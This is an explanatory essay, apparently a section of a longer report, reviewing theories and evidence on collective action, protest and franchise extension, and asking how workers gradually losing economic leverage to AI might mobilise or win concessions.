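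The theory rules out too much. Millions of people have marched or gone on strike for little or no private reward. Gieczewski and Kocak (2023), in *Collective Procrastination and Protest Cycles*, point out that much of this mismatch comes from assuming that people are selfish. One more helper has a one-in-a-million chance of winning the workers $2 billion, so the expected gain to all the workers together is $2,000. A helper who values a stranger's dollar at one cent would value that gain at $20, enough to justify the bus fare. In a larger group, each helper is less likely to tip the outcome, but more people would benefit if they did.

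Even slight concern for others can therefore overcome the free-rider problem, provided that one person's help raises the campaign's chance of success by about one in a million. However generous people are, they will stay at home if they think it has no chance.

### Grievance

In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr started from people's anger instead of their calculations. His central concept was relative deprivation, the gap between what people believe they are entitled to and what they believe they can get and keep. A worker who feels entitled to $50,000 a year and can earn it has no gap. A gap opens if the worker's attainable pay falls to $40,000, which Gurr called "decremental" deprivation, or if expectations rise to $60,000 while attainable pay stays the same ("aspirational" deprivation). In the "progressive" form, expectations and attainable pay rise together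 for years, then attainable pay falls while expectations keep rising.

Gurr thought that whether deprivation led to revolt also depended on whether people thought violence was justified, and on how the government's force and support compared with those of its opponents. But he made discontent the starting point of political violence, and later researchers have disputed this part of his theory most.

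The idea of relative deprivation came from research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Military policemen, who were seldom promoted, complained less about promotion than airmen, who were promoted often. Each man compared himself with others in his own branch. Walker and Smith report in *Fifty Years of Relative Deprivation Research* that most working women compare their position with that of other working women, not their male colleagues. Translators whose fees fall together may therefore feel less deprived than their incomes would suggest.

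Slow loss also gives expectations time to fall. If the pay people can get drops by $500 a year and the pay they think they deserve drops with it, they can be $10,000 worse off after 20 years without ever feeling a large gap between the two. Relative disempowerment with rising incomes would produce even less anger, unless people felt entitled to influence for its own sake. Recent graduates are the most likely exception, because they studied for careers they had reason to expect, so a fall in junior hiring immediately opens a gap.

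Tests have found little support for a link between discontent and revolt. Snyder and Tilly found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, cites their result against theories like Gurr's. Walker and Smith add that researchers often used relative deprivation to explain events after the fact, and that research on it progressed "only fitfully". An encyclopedia entry on *Relative Deprivation* names several economists and political scientists, including Paul Collier and James Fearon, who dispute that it plays a primary role in rebellion.

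Grievances are so common, and revolts so rare, that grievances alone can hardly predict revolts. Most English parishes with a recorded threshing machine had no riot in the Swing disturbances. But Caprettini and Voth found that the machines did make riots more likely, so a grievance with a definite local cause can evidently raise the odds of revolt. Looking back after 40 years, Gurr still held in *Why Men Rebel Redux* that analysis must begin with what people's grievances are, though he had come to prefer the terms "grievances" and "sense of injustice" to "relative deprivation".

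### Resources and opportunity

At the other extreme, the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald assumed in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977) that a society nearly always contains enough discontent to supply a movement. They argued that mobilisation, the process by which people with a grievance become an organised group that acts, depends on the varying supply of money, labour, premises, skilled organisers and media attention, and on how well organisations can use them. Campaign organisations compete for these resources much as firms compete for customers, and may even create the discontent they need.

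Some of these resources come from people who expect no direct benefit, whom McCarthy and Zald called "conscience constituents". For example, a wealthy foundation can pay the staff of a campaign on behalf of badly paid translators. A large donor, like a company in a privileged group, can get round the free-rider problem by financing the effort alone. This funding also gives the donor a say in what the campaign demands.

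In resource theory, slow change is not in itself an obstacle to organising, because an organisation with a steady income can pursue an issue for decades, as environmental groups do. But people who lose work to AI also lose the means to pay union dues, and a union with fewer members can afford fewer organisers. Movements would therefore tend to form where people still have resources, which may not be where the losses are worst. McCarthy and Zald expected movements to grow in prosperous times, when people had money and time to spare, whereas Gurr's theory suggests that a sharp disappointment does more to make them grow.

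In *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978), Charles Tilly thought that organisation had two parts, membership of a recognised category and ties among the people in it. Nottinghamshire knitters had both, since they identified with their trade and knew one another. Economists invented the category of "AI-exposed occupations", and most people in it, such as an accountant and an illustrator who may face the same software, have no ties to one another.

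Tilly also distinguished between threats and opportunities. He expected a threat to provoke more action than an opportunity of the same size, partly because people value what they already have and can defend it through their existing routines. His theory therefore allows for resistance to a loss, so long as people recognise it as a threat. A threat is easy to recognise when a tax collector or recruiting officer arrives in a village, but harder when a firm fills only four of its usual ten junior posts and the people it would have hired for the other six never learn of them.

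Political opportunity refers to conditions outside a movement, such as divided elites or a close election, that make success more likely. Doug McAdam used the idea to explain the American civil rights movement in *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency* (1982). He named three conditions: a favourable change in politics, organisations the group already controlled, and a shift from resignation to the belief that people could change their situation.

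In McAdam's account, the decline of the southern cotton economy contributed to all three. Planters came to depend less on a large, cheap and submissive black workforce. Many black families moved to northern cities, where they could vote and where both parties had reason to court them. Others moved to southern towns, where larger black churches, colleges and branches of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (a civil rights organisation) could sustain a campaign. When black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, boycotted the city's buses in 1955 and 1956, churches supplied leaders, meeting places and money.

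Black southerners gained political influence even as cotton planters came to need them less, because many could move to places where their votes counted and employers wanted their labour. This suggests that losing economic leverage need not weaken people politically. If AI displaced workers everywhere at once, they would have no equivalent of Chicago or Detroit to move to. They would keep their votes, however, and uneven job losses might be concentrated in a few closely fought districts.

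McAdam's evidence also counts against McCarthy and Zald on the role of outside money. Donations to civil rights organisations from outside the movement rose mainly after protest had surged, so donors were responding to the movement more than creating it. Resources still mattered, since churches and colleges are resources too, but the evidence shows that people with little money can start a movement through organisations they built for other purposes.

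On this account, people act when political conditions allow, as reformers did in 1831 when Whigs and Tories were divided. A gradual loss neither causes revolt nor prevents it. An opening might come early, while workers can still strike, or late, when they have little power left besides the vote. The theory is less useful for predicting when an opening will come, because researchers usually identify one after somebody has used it.

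### Naming the problem

Even an organised group with a political opening must decide what is wrong. David Snow and Robert Benford studied how movements do this in *Ideology, Frame Resonance, and Participant Mobilization* (1988), drawing many of their examples from campaigns against nuclear weapons. They divided this work, which they called framing, into three tasks. A movement must identify the problem and who or what is to blame, propose a remedy that includes a plan for achieving it, and call people to act, because someone who accepts the diagnosis and the remedy may still leave the work to others.

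A frame also has to fit what people know. Snow and Benford asked whether the evidence seemed to support it, whether it matched people's experience, and whether it fit familiar stories in their culture. When a bank replaces 45 named people with a voice bot, a union's frame can meet all three tests. A graduate's failed job search is much harder to diagnose convincingly, because economists disagree about the cause.

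Social Change Lab, which studies protest and wants a movement for AI safety, made a similar point in *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence in June 2025. The group observed that automation is gradual, that algorithms often reinforce inequalities people have grown used to, and that most people were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it. It placed some hope in trigger events, such as sudden mass unemployment or a disastrous failure of an autonomous weapon, but said that such events mostly strengthen movements that already exist. The Chernobyl disaster, for example, helped anti-nuclear campaigners who had been organising for years.

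Framing theory allows for an outcome that the other theories tend to overlook, in which people respond to a slow loss promptly and in large numbers but blame something other than its cause. Voters exposed to industrial robots, for example, turned to parties that blamed immigrants and foreign competition. If AI's effects are harder to see than those of robots, its opponents may find it even harder to persuade people that AI is the cause.

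### Thresholds and hidden preferences

None of these theories explains well why protest often begins so suddenly. The sociologist Mark Granovetter addressed this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by assuming that people differ in how many others must act before they will. He called that number a person's threshold.

His example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. Another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Two rioters bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and the process continues until all 100 have joined. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would break a window and nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters.

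The average threshold is almost the same in the two crowds, 49.5 in one and 49.51 in the other, but a newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first and a lone troublemaker among law-abiding citizens in the second. It is therefore hard to predict what people will do together from what they want on average.

The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who are acting at time t. At the next step everyone whose threshold has been reached takes part, so

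r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The process stops when r = F(r), when the number of people acting is enough to keep them all in but not enough to draw in anyone else. Large jumps also occur without the artificial spacing from 0 to 99. When Granovetter used thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, a small spread led only about six people out of 100 to riot. Once the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100.

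The model suggests that a slow loss of power would bring a long quiet period that could end abruptly. If a small additional hardship lowered everyone's threshold by one in the crowd where only one person rioted, two people would have a threshold of 1 and all 100 would riot. Earlier hardships of the same size may have had no visible effect.

An uneven loss may not work this way. If it angers only people who would wait for at least 50 others, there is still no one willing to join after the first person, and the riot still stops at one. It also matters whether people who would go first can see one another. If 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, someone who will join only when half the crowd has joined will hold back. But if that person gives friends twice the weight of strangers, and 15 of their 20 friends in the crowd are rioting, to them the share looks like 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and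 they join. People who work from home, or for different employers, have fewer chances to see a colleague go first.

Granovetter also applied the model to strikes. He expected teachers without job security to have higher thresholds than teachers with it, because they risk more by being among a few strikers. By making workers easier to replace, AI may make them both angrier and more cautious. Anger lowers their thresholds but caution raises them, so the model does not guarantee that a slow loss of power will ever lead to a cascade.

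Chance also affects whether people act together, especially when they are scattered. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city whose inhabitants have thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 99%, about half the crowds will produce one rioter or none, because they lack either an instigator or a second person ready to follow. Similar workplaces could therefore react quite differently to the same AI system. A large protest becomes more likely as incidents accumulate. If each incident has a one-in-ten chance of growing into one, ten separate incidents have about a 65% chance of producing at least one.

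The model's weakness is that nobody can observe thresholds beforehand, and almost any sudden uprising fits it afterwards. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, says cascade models were among the strongest influences on the debate about the Arab Spring, the uprisings that spread through Arab countries from late 2010, and criticises them for what they leave unexplained. Granovetter set aside the question of where people's preferences come from, which Gurr and the framing theorists tried to answer.

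The economist Timur Kuran added that observers can fail to see a revolt coming because people who dislike a government pretend to support it as long as its opponents look weak. He calls this preference falsification and uses it to explain surprises such as the fall of the Shah of Iran. In September 1977 a CIA study judged the Shah's position to be very secure, but he fled sixteen months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

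In Kuran's model, people weigh reputation and integrity when they choose which side to support in public. Reputation covers the rewards and penalties that each side can hand out and the company of fellow supporters, and it grows with the size of the side. Integrity matters because people feel discomfort when they say what they do not believe. They ignore the benefits of a revolution itself, because one person's support has a negligible effect on whether it succeeds. Kuran thus accepts the free-rider problem, but revolt is still possible in his model.

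In one of his diagrams, public support for the opposition can settle at zero or at 100%. If people expect support to be below 20%, those who have spoken out fall silent again and it returns to zero. If they expect more than 20%, each new supporter makes it safer for others to join, and support rises to 100%. In a later diagram, private discontent has grown until a fifth of the people, weighted by their influence, want everything the opposition wants. The tipping point has fallen to 15%, but public support is still zero.

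Kuran measures the danger to a regime by the size of the possible shift minus the jump in expected support needed to start it. This measure rises from 0.80 in the first case to 0.85 in the second, though an observer would see no change. More discontent makes a revolt easier to start, but he argues that it cannot start one by itself. Something must also change what people expect of one another, or what they stand to gain and lose by speaking out.

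In the crowd of 100, a little more hardship was enough to get people to act together, because one person was already willing to act alone. In Kuran's diagrams, even the angriest people keep quiet while they are alone, so hardship can increase for years without anyone protesting. Which model better describes a workforce depends on whether it includes someone willing to act alone, and on whether the employer dismisses that person before anyone else notices.

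The sociologist Charles Kurzman's 1996 study of the Iranian revolution supports the emphasis on expectations. He found that Iranians joined the protests because they thought the opposition was strong, although the state had not obviously weakened. This finding is a problem for a theory of political opportunity based only on the condition of the state.

Preference falsification seems more likely in workplaces than in national politics. An employee who resents a new AI tool may praise it to a manager whose career depends on it, and colleagues who hear the praise may conclude that they are alone in resenting the tool. Citizens of a democracy can at least vote in secret and answer surveys anonymously. Kuran has nonetheless extended the argument to democracies, citing the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election in 2016 in an interview with Persuasion. The American example is doubtful, because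 a review by the American Association for Public Opinion Research found little evidence that Trump's supporters had hidden their views from pollsters. It pointed instead to voters who decided late and to state polls that overrepresented graduates.

### From fixed causes to mechanisms

By the end of the 1990s many scholars explained movements by a standard list of opportunities, organisations and frames. In *Dynamics of Contention* (2001), McAdam and Tilly joined the political scientist Sidney Tarrow in criticising the approach they had helped to create. They argued that the list was too static, because movements change these conditions as they act. An opportunity matters only if people perceive it, and a church or a club becomes a base for protest only if someone wins its members over.

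In *Dynamics of Contention* (2001), Doug McAdam, Sidney Tarrow and Charles Tilly proposed to study mechanisms, meaning events that change relations among people in much the same way in different settings. Their cases included the Mau Mau revolt in Kenya and the fall of Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines. One mechanism is brokerage, in which a person or organisation connects previously unlinked groups. Another is the attribution of similarity, in which people in different places come to see themselves as sharing a situation. When the two occur together, a local dispute can grow into a national one.

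This approach is useful for thinking about losses spread over many occupations. A translator and a call-centre worker are unlikely to join forces just because software threatens them both. Somebody must bring them together, and they must decide that they share a problem. Whether that happens may depend on a few organisers or on an argument between two unions, which no measure of grievance or resources would capture. Jedlička takes a similar view of AI, listing mobilisation and countermobilisation among the mechanisms that could interrupt, reverse or redirect its spread.

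This approach loses predictive power, because a long list of mechanisms that may combine in any order can describe almost every outcome once it has happened. McAdam, Tarrow and Tilly deliberately gave up the search for general laws of revolt, since they did not believe any existed.

### Whether slow loss prevents revolt or delays it

| Theory | When people mobilise | What it implies for a gradual loss |
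|---|---|---|
| Free-rider problem | When the group is small, or helpers get a separate reward | Most people stay passive; compact trades act for themselves |
| Relative deprivation | When they get much less than they feel entitled to | Little anger if expectations fall too; more among graduates |
| Resource mobilisation | When organisations can gather money, staff and attention | Protest follows resources, which the loss itself may drain |
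| Political opportunity | When organised people see an opening | The timing depends on politics more than on the loss |
| Framing | When they share a diagnosis, a remedy and a reason to act | Rival explanations may direct anger elsewhere |
| Thresholds | When enough people act to draw in the next | Long quiet, then possibly a sudden cascade |
| Preference falsification | When hidden opponents learn how many they are | Discontent builds unseen until an event exposes it |
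| Mechanisms | When events connect groups and change how they see themselves | No fixed prediction; much depends on who links the occupations |

The theories differ most in how they explain a quiet population. If Olson is right, or if expectations fall as fast as incomes, people can go on losing indefinitely without a revolt. If people are quiet because each is waiting for others to act, or because they are hiding what they think, the quiet may end within weeks. Both explanations predict few strikes and small demonstrations, so neither measure can show which is right. Anonymous surveys would help more. Widespread private anger would be evidence against the idea that expectations have fallen with incomes, though it would still be compatible with Olson's free-rider problem.

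People who are neither selfish nor afraid may still delay. Gieczewski and Kocak show this with an example of two citizens who have two chances to protest. The regime falls only if both protest on the same occasion, and each loses something by trying. Neither is quite sure how much the other values the change. Suppose the loss is 1, and they value a gain at the second chance at 90% of the same gain at the first. For any gain between 2 and 11, they will most likely wait for the second chance, although both would be better off protesting at the first. If there were no second chance, they would protest at the first.

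Gieczewski and Kocak call this collective procrastination. Their larger model, with many partly altruistic citizens, also produces it, along with waves of protest separated by quiet periods. In the same model, people become more willing to act now if they expect worse conditions later. Gieczewski and Kocak give the example of Hong Kong in 2019, where protesters feared they would permanently lose their freedoms if they failed.

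Both effects apply when leverage is lost gradually. Workers who expect to be easier to replace in five years have a reason to strike this year, but if they expect to be nearly as hard to replace next year, they also have a reason to wait, and may have the same reason again the following year. The two citizens in the example know which chance is their last, but with AI, neither workers nor their employers know how long the workers will be needed.

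## When mass pressure has won concessions: research from 2000 to 2022

Strikes and protests win concessions only if the other side finds it worthwhile to give way. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) asked why the rulers of nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer people who were likely to tax them. They concluded that the rulers feared revolution, and that nobody would have believed a promise to redistribute wealth without extending the vote.

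### When revolt pays

Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides, gives the argument in its simplest form. A rich minority governs a poorer majority. The rich receive a share θ of national income, which leaves 1 − θ for everyone else. If the majority revolts, it wins and takes everything, but the upheaval permanently destroys a share μ of the economy, so only 1 − μ remains. Revolt pays when

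1 − μ > 1 − θ, or more simply θ > μ.

The condition is met when the rich hold a larger share of income than the revolt would destroy. The size of the majority doesn't affect the condition, because the same number of people divide the money whether or not they revolt.

Suppose national income is $100 billion a year, of which the rich receive $60 billion and the majority $40 billion. If a revolt would destroy 50% of the economy and leave the rest to the majority, the majority would receive $50 billion a year, a gain of $10 billion. If it would destroy 70%, the majority would receive only $30 billion and would be better off not revolting.

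Acemoglu and Robinson avoid the free-rider problem by assuming that the winners can refuse a share to anyone who did not take part. That is plausible for confiscated land but not for a law or an industry-wide wage. They also set aside the possibility that people stay at home because they expect others to do the same. The condition therefore identifies when a majority would gain from revolt but does not show that it will manage to revolt.

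### Why a passing threat can win a lasting right

A majority can seldom revolt at will. A slump or a lost war may give it an opportunity, but its organisation may have collapsed a year later. In the model, such an opportunity arises each year with probability q. In all other years a revolt would destroy everything, so nobody attempts one.

Suppose that when an opening comes, the rich can transfer at most $20 billion a year, because heavier taxes would drive too much work out of the taxed economy. The majority would then have $60 billion, more than the $50 billion it could get by revolting. But once the threat has passed, the rich have no reason to keep paying. If openings come in one year out of ten, and people value next year's income at 95% of this year's, the payments are worth as much as a permanent $2.9 billion a year. The majority would in effect have $42.9 billion a year, less than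 it could get by revolting, so it would do better to revolt while it can.

The vote makes the offer believable because a majority that can vote sets the taxes itself and receives its $60 billion every year, whether or not people are still protesting. It has exchanged a temporary power to disrupt for a lasting legal power. The rich lose at least $20 billion a year, but they would have lost all $60 billion in a revolution.

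This reasoning implies that a better organised population may be less likely to win the vote. If openings came every other year, the offer of money would be worth $10.5 billion a year, just enough to prevent a revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state without becoming a democracy, while Britain and France, where unions were weak, extended the vote. The West Coast longshoremen could likewise take money in 1960 because they could still close the ports if employers stopped paying. AI may leave other workers without that security.

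Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) posted a correction to the paper because the original result was too simple. The 2026 slides include cases in which the rich extend the vote only some of the time and revolutions break out. People who expect to get the vote at the next opportunity may accept money now, which tempts the rich to delay reform. The example is such a case. If the majority were certain of winning the vote next time, taking the money now and waiting would be worth about $54 billion a year, more than it could gain by revolting. But if the rich always delayed reform, the majority could not be certain of winning the vote.

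The rich can also use force. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites create democracy when repression is expensive and their promises are worthless. The rich pay for a crackdown only when a threat arises. In the example, even if each crackdown cost them a whole year's income of $60 billion, the expense would be equivalent to $8.7 billion a year, less than half of what they would lose by granting the vote. On these figures, they would always choose repression as long as their soldiers obeyed.

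Acemoglu expects democracy to emerge at intermediate levels of inequality. When inequality is low, the majority has too little to gain from revolt. As inequality rises, the majority has more reason to revolt, but the rich also have more to lose from democracy, and at very high levels they choose repression.

### The historical record

The British reform of 1867 fits the theory well. In the 1850s Lord John Russell proposed giving the vote to better-off workers to prevent a revival of radicalism, but most of the Commons saw no need. Reform passed only after a sharp economic downturn, the founding of the Reform League and riots in Hyde Park in July 1866. The electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, and workers became the majority of voters in every urban constituency. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Income inequality, which had been rising for decades,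 fell between 1871 and 1901.

The Reform Act of 1832 fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model less well. Aidt and Franck found that rural riots helped bring it about, but the rioters did not get the vote. In the model, extending the vote to only part of the population achieves nothing if the poor remain outvoted, because they still have no assurance of future transfers. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest adding a middle class to the model to account for gradual reform. But the rich may then have extended the vote to gain an ally against the poor rather than to assure the poor of future transfers.

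The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away again. A legal right lasts longer than a mass protest, but someone still has to enforce it. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850 and suffered a coup in 1851. In *Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson drop this assumption and note that several Latin American coups aimed to reduce redistribution.

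Other scholars give fear a smaller role. Some historians think rival parties extended the vote to win new supporters. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that part of the elite wanted a larger electorate because politicians would then compete by offering public services instead of favours to a few voters. Oded Galor and Omer Moav suggest that reform helped employers get an educated workforce. If so, reform was an example of the implicit influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, party competition and middle-class pressure contributed, especially to votes for women. But they maintain that the threat of revolution mattered most in extending the vote to poorer people in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

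Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested this claim across Europe and found that countries widened the vote after revolutionary events elsewhere, which supports the theory. But a revolution in a neighbouring country can also spread democratic ideas, so some governments may have acted from conviction or under peaceful pressure.

It is also uncertain how much the majority gains economically from the vote. According to Acemoglu's slides, *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) found that democracies raise more tax but have little or no effect on inequality. One possible reason follows from Olson's argument about small groups. In another of Acemoglu's models, a few landowners pay for lobbying, bribery or private force, and they spend enough extra under democracy to cancel out the citizens' new advantage, so they are as likely to get their way as before. This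 result holds only if there is no limit to what their money can buy. Where democracy does limit it, the citizens keep some of their advantage.

### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

Acemoglu and Robinson treat revolt as a single act that always succeeds. Meanwhile, political scientists had begun to measure how often different kinds of campaigns succeed. Erica Chenoweth, who had studied terrorism and civil war, assumed in 2006 that only violence had brought about major political change, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019). A workshop that year led Chenoweth to test this assumption with Maria Stephan, a specialist in nonviolent conflict.

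Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all of them sought to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or create a separate state. To be included, a campaign had to last beyond a single riot and have recognisable leaders. Stephan and Chenoweth classed a campaign as violent if it committed a significant amount of violence, and as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. A campaign that won only part of its goal, such as limited autonomy instead of independence, was a limited success.

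By these rules, 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that ordinary people are more willing to join a movement that does not ask them to kill, and that a government harms itself more by attacking unarmed crowds than armed ones. Officials and soldiers can also change sides more safely when the opposition is not shooting at them.

The East Timorese tried both methods after Indonesia invaded in 1975. By 1980 the Indonesian army had destroyed most of the armed resistance, and nearly a third of the population had died. From 1988 a network of students and other activists organised protests, often during visits by foreign dignitaries. On 12 November 1991 Indonesian troops fired on a funeral procession and killed more than 200 people. A British film-maker recorded the shooting, and the footage caused international outrage. The activists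 then began to seek allies among Indonesians who opposed Suharto's dictatorship. Indonesia allowed a referendum in 1999, after Suharto had fallen, and nearly 80% of voters chose independence. The Timorese had little that Indonesia needed, so they depended on people with more leverage over its government.

Stephan and Chenoweth found that defections by the police or army were strongly associated with success. They counted only large-scale breakdowns in obedience, not individual desertions. Such breakdowns occurred in about 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones. Among nonviolent campaigns, the odds of success over failure were about 46 times as high when a breakdown occurred. A campaign with a 30% chance of success without a breakdown would have about a 95% chance with one.

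The number is weaker evidence than it appears, because soldiers may desert a government they can see is about to fall. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded defections up to the end of each campaign and acknowledge that their design cannot establish what caused what. They expected nonviolent methods to produce more defections than violence did, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had no measure of defections by civil servants, which may have mattered more than soldiers' defections in some of the eastern European revolutions of 1989.

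Stephan and Chenoweth's list of campaigns has attracted the most criticism. They took most violent campaigns from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, but they found nonviolent ones through histories and experts, who are more likely to remember large movements. A peaceful movement that the police crushed in its first week would probably be missing. They call this the major limitation of their study and asked specialists to name failures they had overlooked. Alexei Anisin objects that they still left out failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions, according to the encyclopedia entry *3.5% rule*. He adds that they overlooked the stones, sticks and burning cars that helped some supposedly nonviolent movements win. Chenoweth and Christopher Wiley Shay have since enlarged and corrected the dataset.

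Missing failures alone would remove the advantage of nonviolence only if there were about 104 of them for every 100 nonviolent campaigns on the list. That would lower the success rate from 53% to 26%, the rate for violent campaigns. The list of violent campaigns must also omit many failures, since most armed groups never fight a war with 1,000 deaths. Misclassification may be the more serious problem, because moving a successful campaign from one category to the other changes both rates.

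### The 3.5% figure and the decline since 2010

Chenoweth is better known for the simpler claim that no government has withstood a movement in which 3.5% of the population took part. The 3.5% is the share present at a single peak event, not the total over months, as Commons Library explains. In the United States, that would be about 12 million of roughly 340 million people protesting at once.

*Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) describes the rule as a tendency in past movements that may not hold in future ones. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak, and most successful mass movements never reached 3.5%. Chenoweth warns that gathering a crowd of that size without building wider public support does not guarantee success. Chenoweth also thinks organisation, momentum and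 strategic leadership are probably as important as numbers and often develop before turnout grows. A movement that can bring out one person in 30 usually has many more sympathisers who stay at home, and some of them may work for the government.

Success rates have also fallen. Waging Nonviolence (2017), a publication sympathetic to nonviolent campaigns, reported that they succeeded more than half the time on average between 1940 and 2010, but much less often from 2010 to 2016. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*, previewing a later book by Chenoweth, reported that under 34% of nonviolent revolutions and 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Nonviolent campaigns still succeeded more often than violent ones, but the 53% figure comes from an earlier period.

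Chenoweth argued in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that governments had become better at resisting such movements and that the movements had changed too. By her count, average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. She also thought organisers relied too heavily on street demonstrations, which are quicker to arrange than strikes and other non-cooperation. A march shows how many people object but does not by itself deprive a government of anything it needs. In *The AI and Democracy Movements Workshop*, a postscript written in 2025, Chenoweth observed that governments and companies had adopted AI much faster than protest movements had.

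### Rain and the effect of a protest

Researchers who compare campaigns cannot easily separate the effect of a protest from the effect of the discontent that produced it. If a town holds a large rally and then votes for the party the protesters favour, its voters may have been moving towards that party already. Researchers can use rain to address this problem, because it keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics.

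Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag, Stan Veuger and David Yanagizawa-Drott used this idea in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013). On 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing American income tax returns, the conservative Tea Party movement held hundreds of rallies against taxes and government spending. The economists compared places that were equally likely to have rain at that time of year, only some of which had rain that day. Places that stayed dry had larger rallies. Local Tea Party organisations later grew stronger in these places, and more residents adopted the movement's views. Republicans also won more votes there in the 2010 congressional elections, and the places' representatives voted more conservatively in Congress.

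Each additional Tea Party protester produced well over one additional Republican vote, so the rallies must have persuaded or mobilised people who did not attend. Part of the effect seems to have come from local groups that grew out of successful first meetings. This is good evidence that one day's turnout can matter, but weather systems cover whole regions, so the hundreds of rallies were not all independent tests. The Tea Party also had a major party ready to adopt its demands, and a movement without such an ally might gain much less from a crowd of the same size.

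Protest can turn voters against the protesters' cause. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5%. These protests also led newspapers and members of Congress to talk more about civil rights, especially when police or white vigilantes attacked the marchers. When protesters started the violence, news coverage and political debate turned to crime and disorder.

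To isolate the effect of violence, Wasow used differences in rainfall in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King, because riots were less likely where it rained. He estimates that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans and probably decided that year's presidential election, which Richard Nixon won by less than one percentage point of the popular vote. The range is wide, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

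A riot can still win support for a local demand. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) compared ballots before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, which followed the acquittal of police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a black motorist. Voters near the riot became more willing to fund public schools, and more black and white residents registered as Democrats. A riot's effect seems to depend largely on which voters decide the outcome. Los Angeles had many voters who already sympathised with the rioters' complaints, whereas Nixon could win by attracting white voters across the country who did not.

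### How a radical wing affects moderates

Most movements contain groups that disagree about tactics. Researchers call the more extreme groups a radical flank and ask whether they help or harm the moderates. A radical group could make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or it could discredit the whole cause.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which participants read about or watched protests that used different tactics. Participants supported a movement less when its own members blocked roads or damaged property, largely because they found it harder to identify with the protesters. The dilemma is that these actions also attract publicity.

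Two years later Willer and Feinberg joined Brent Simpson to test how a radical group affects support for moderates in the same movement. In two online experiments, 2,772 people read about a moderate group that campaigned for animal rights or against climate change, and some also read about a radical group. Participants supported the moderates more if the radical group used radical tactics, because the moderates then seemed less radical. A group with radical demands but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

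The two sets of results are compatible, since protesters who block roads may lose support for themselves while increasing it for a more moderate organisation. But the participants gave their opinions immediately after reading short descriptions that made the groups easy to tell apart. Outside an experiment, opponents have an incentive to blur the difference.

A survey by Social Change Lab came closer to ordinary conditions. It questioned about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were also more likely to have increased their support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established moderate organisation. The survey had no comparison group that the protests had not reached, so some people may simply have begun to follow climate news more closely and warmed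 to Friends of the Earth as a result.

Armed flanks seem to be less useful. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared nonviolent campaigns with and without an armed movement alongside them. They found no consistent direct effect on success, but an armed movement was associated with lower turnout in the nonviolent campaign, which is a serious disadvantage if numbers help a campaign win. Damaging property and blocking roads fall between petitioning and armed rebellion, and the experiments do not establish at what point a radical flank begins to drive supporters away.

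### From governments to a technology

Most of this research concerns attempts to topple governments, widen the vote or influence elections and laws. Stephan and Chenoweth excluded major social and economic campaigns, including the American civil rights movement. Their success rates therefore cannot be used to estimate the chances of a campaign against job losses, let alone one against a particular use of AI.

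A government is also an unusual target because it usually has one capital and one chain of command, and it can collapse in a day if the police and army refuse to act. Several companies in different countries develop AI, and if one gives way, the others can continue. The people best placed to withhold cooperation from a developer are its engineers, suppliers and customers, and a street protest may include few of them. The closest equivalent to an army defecting would be much of a company's technical staff refusing to work.

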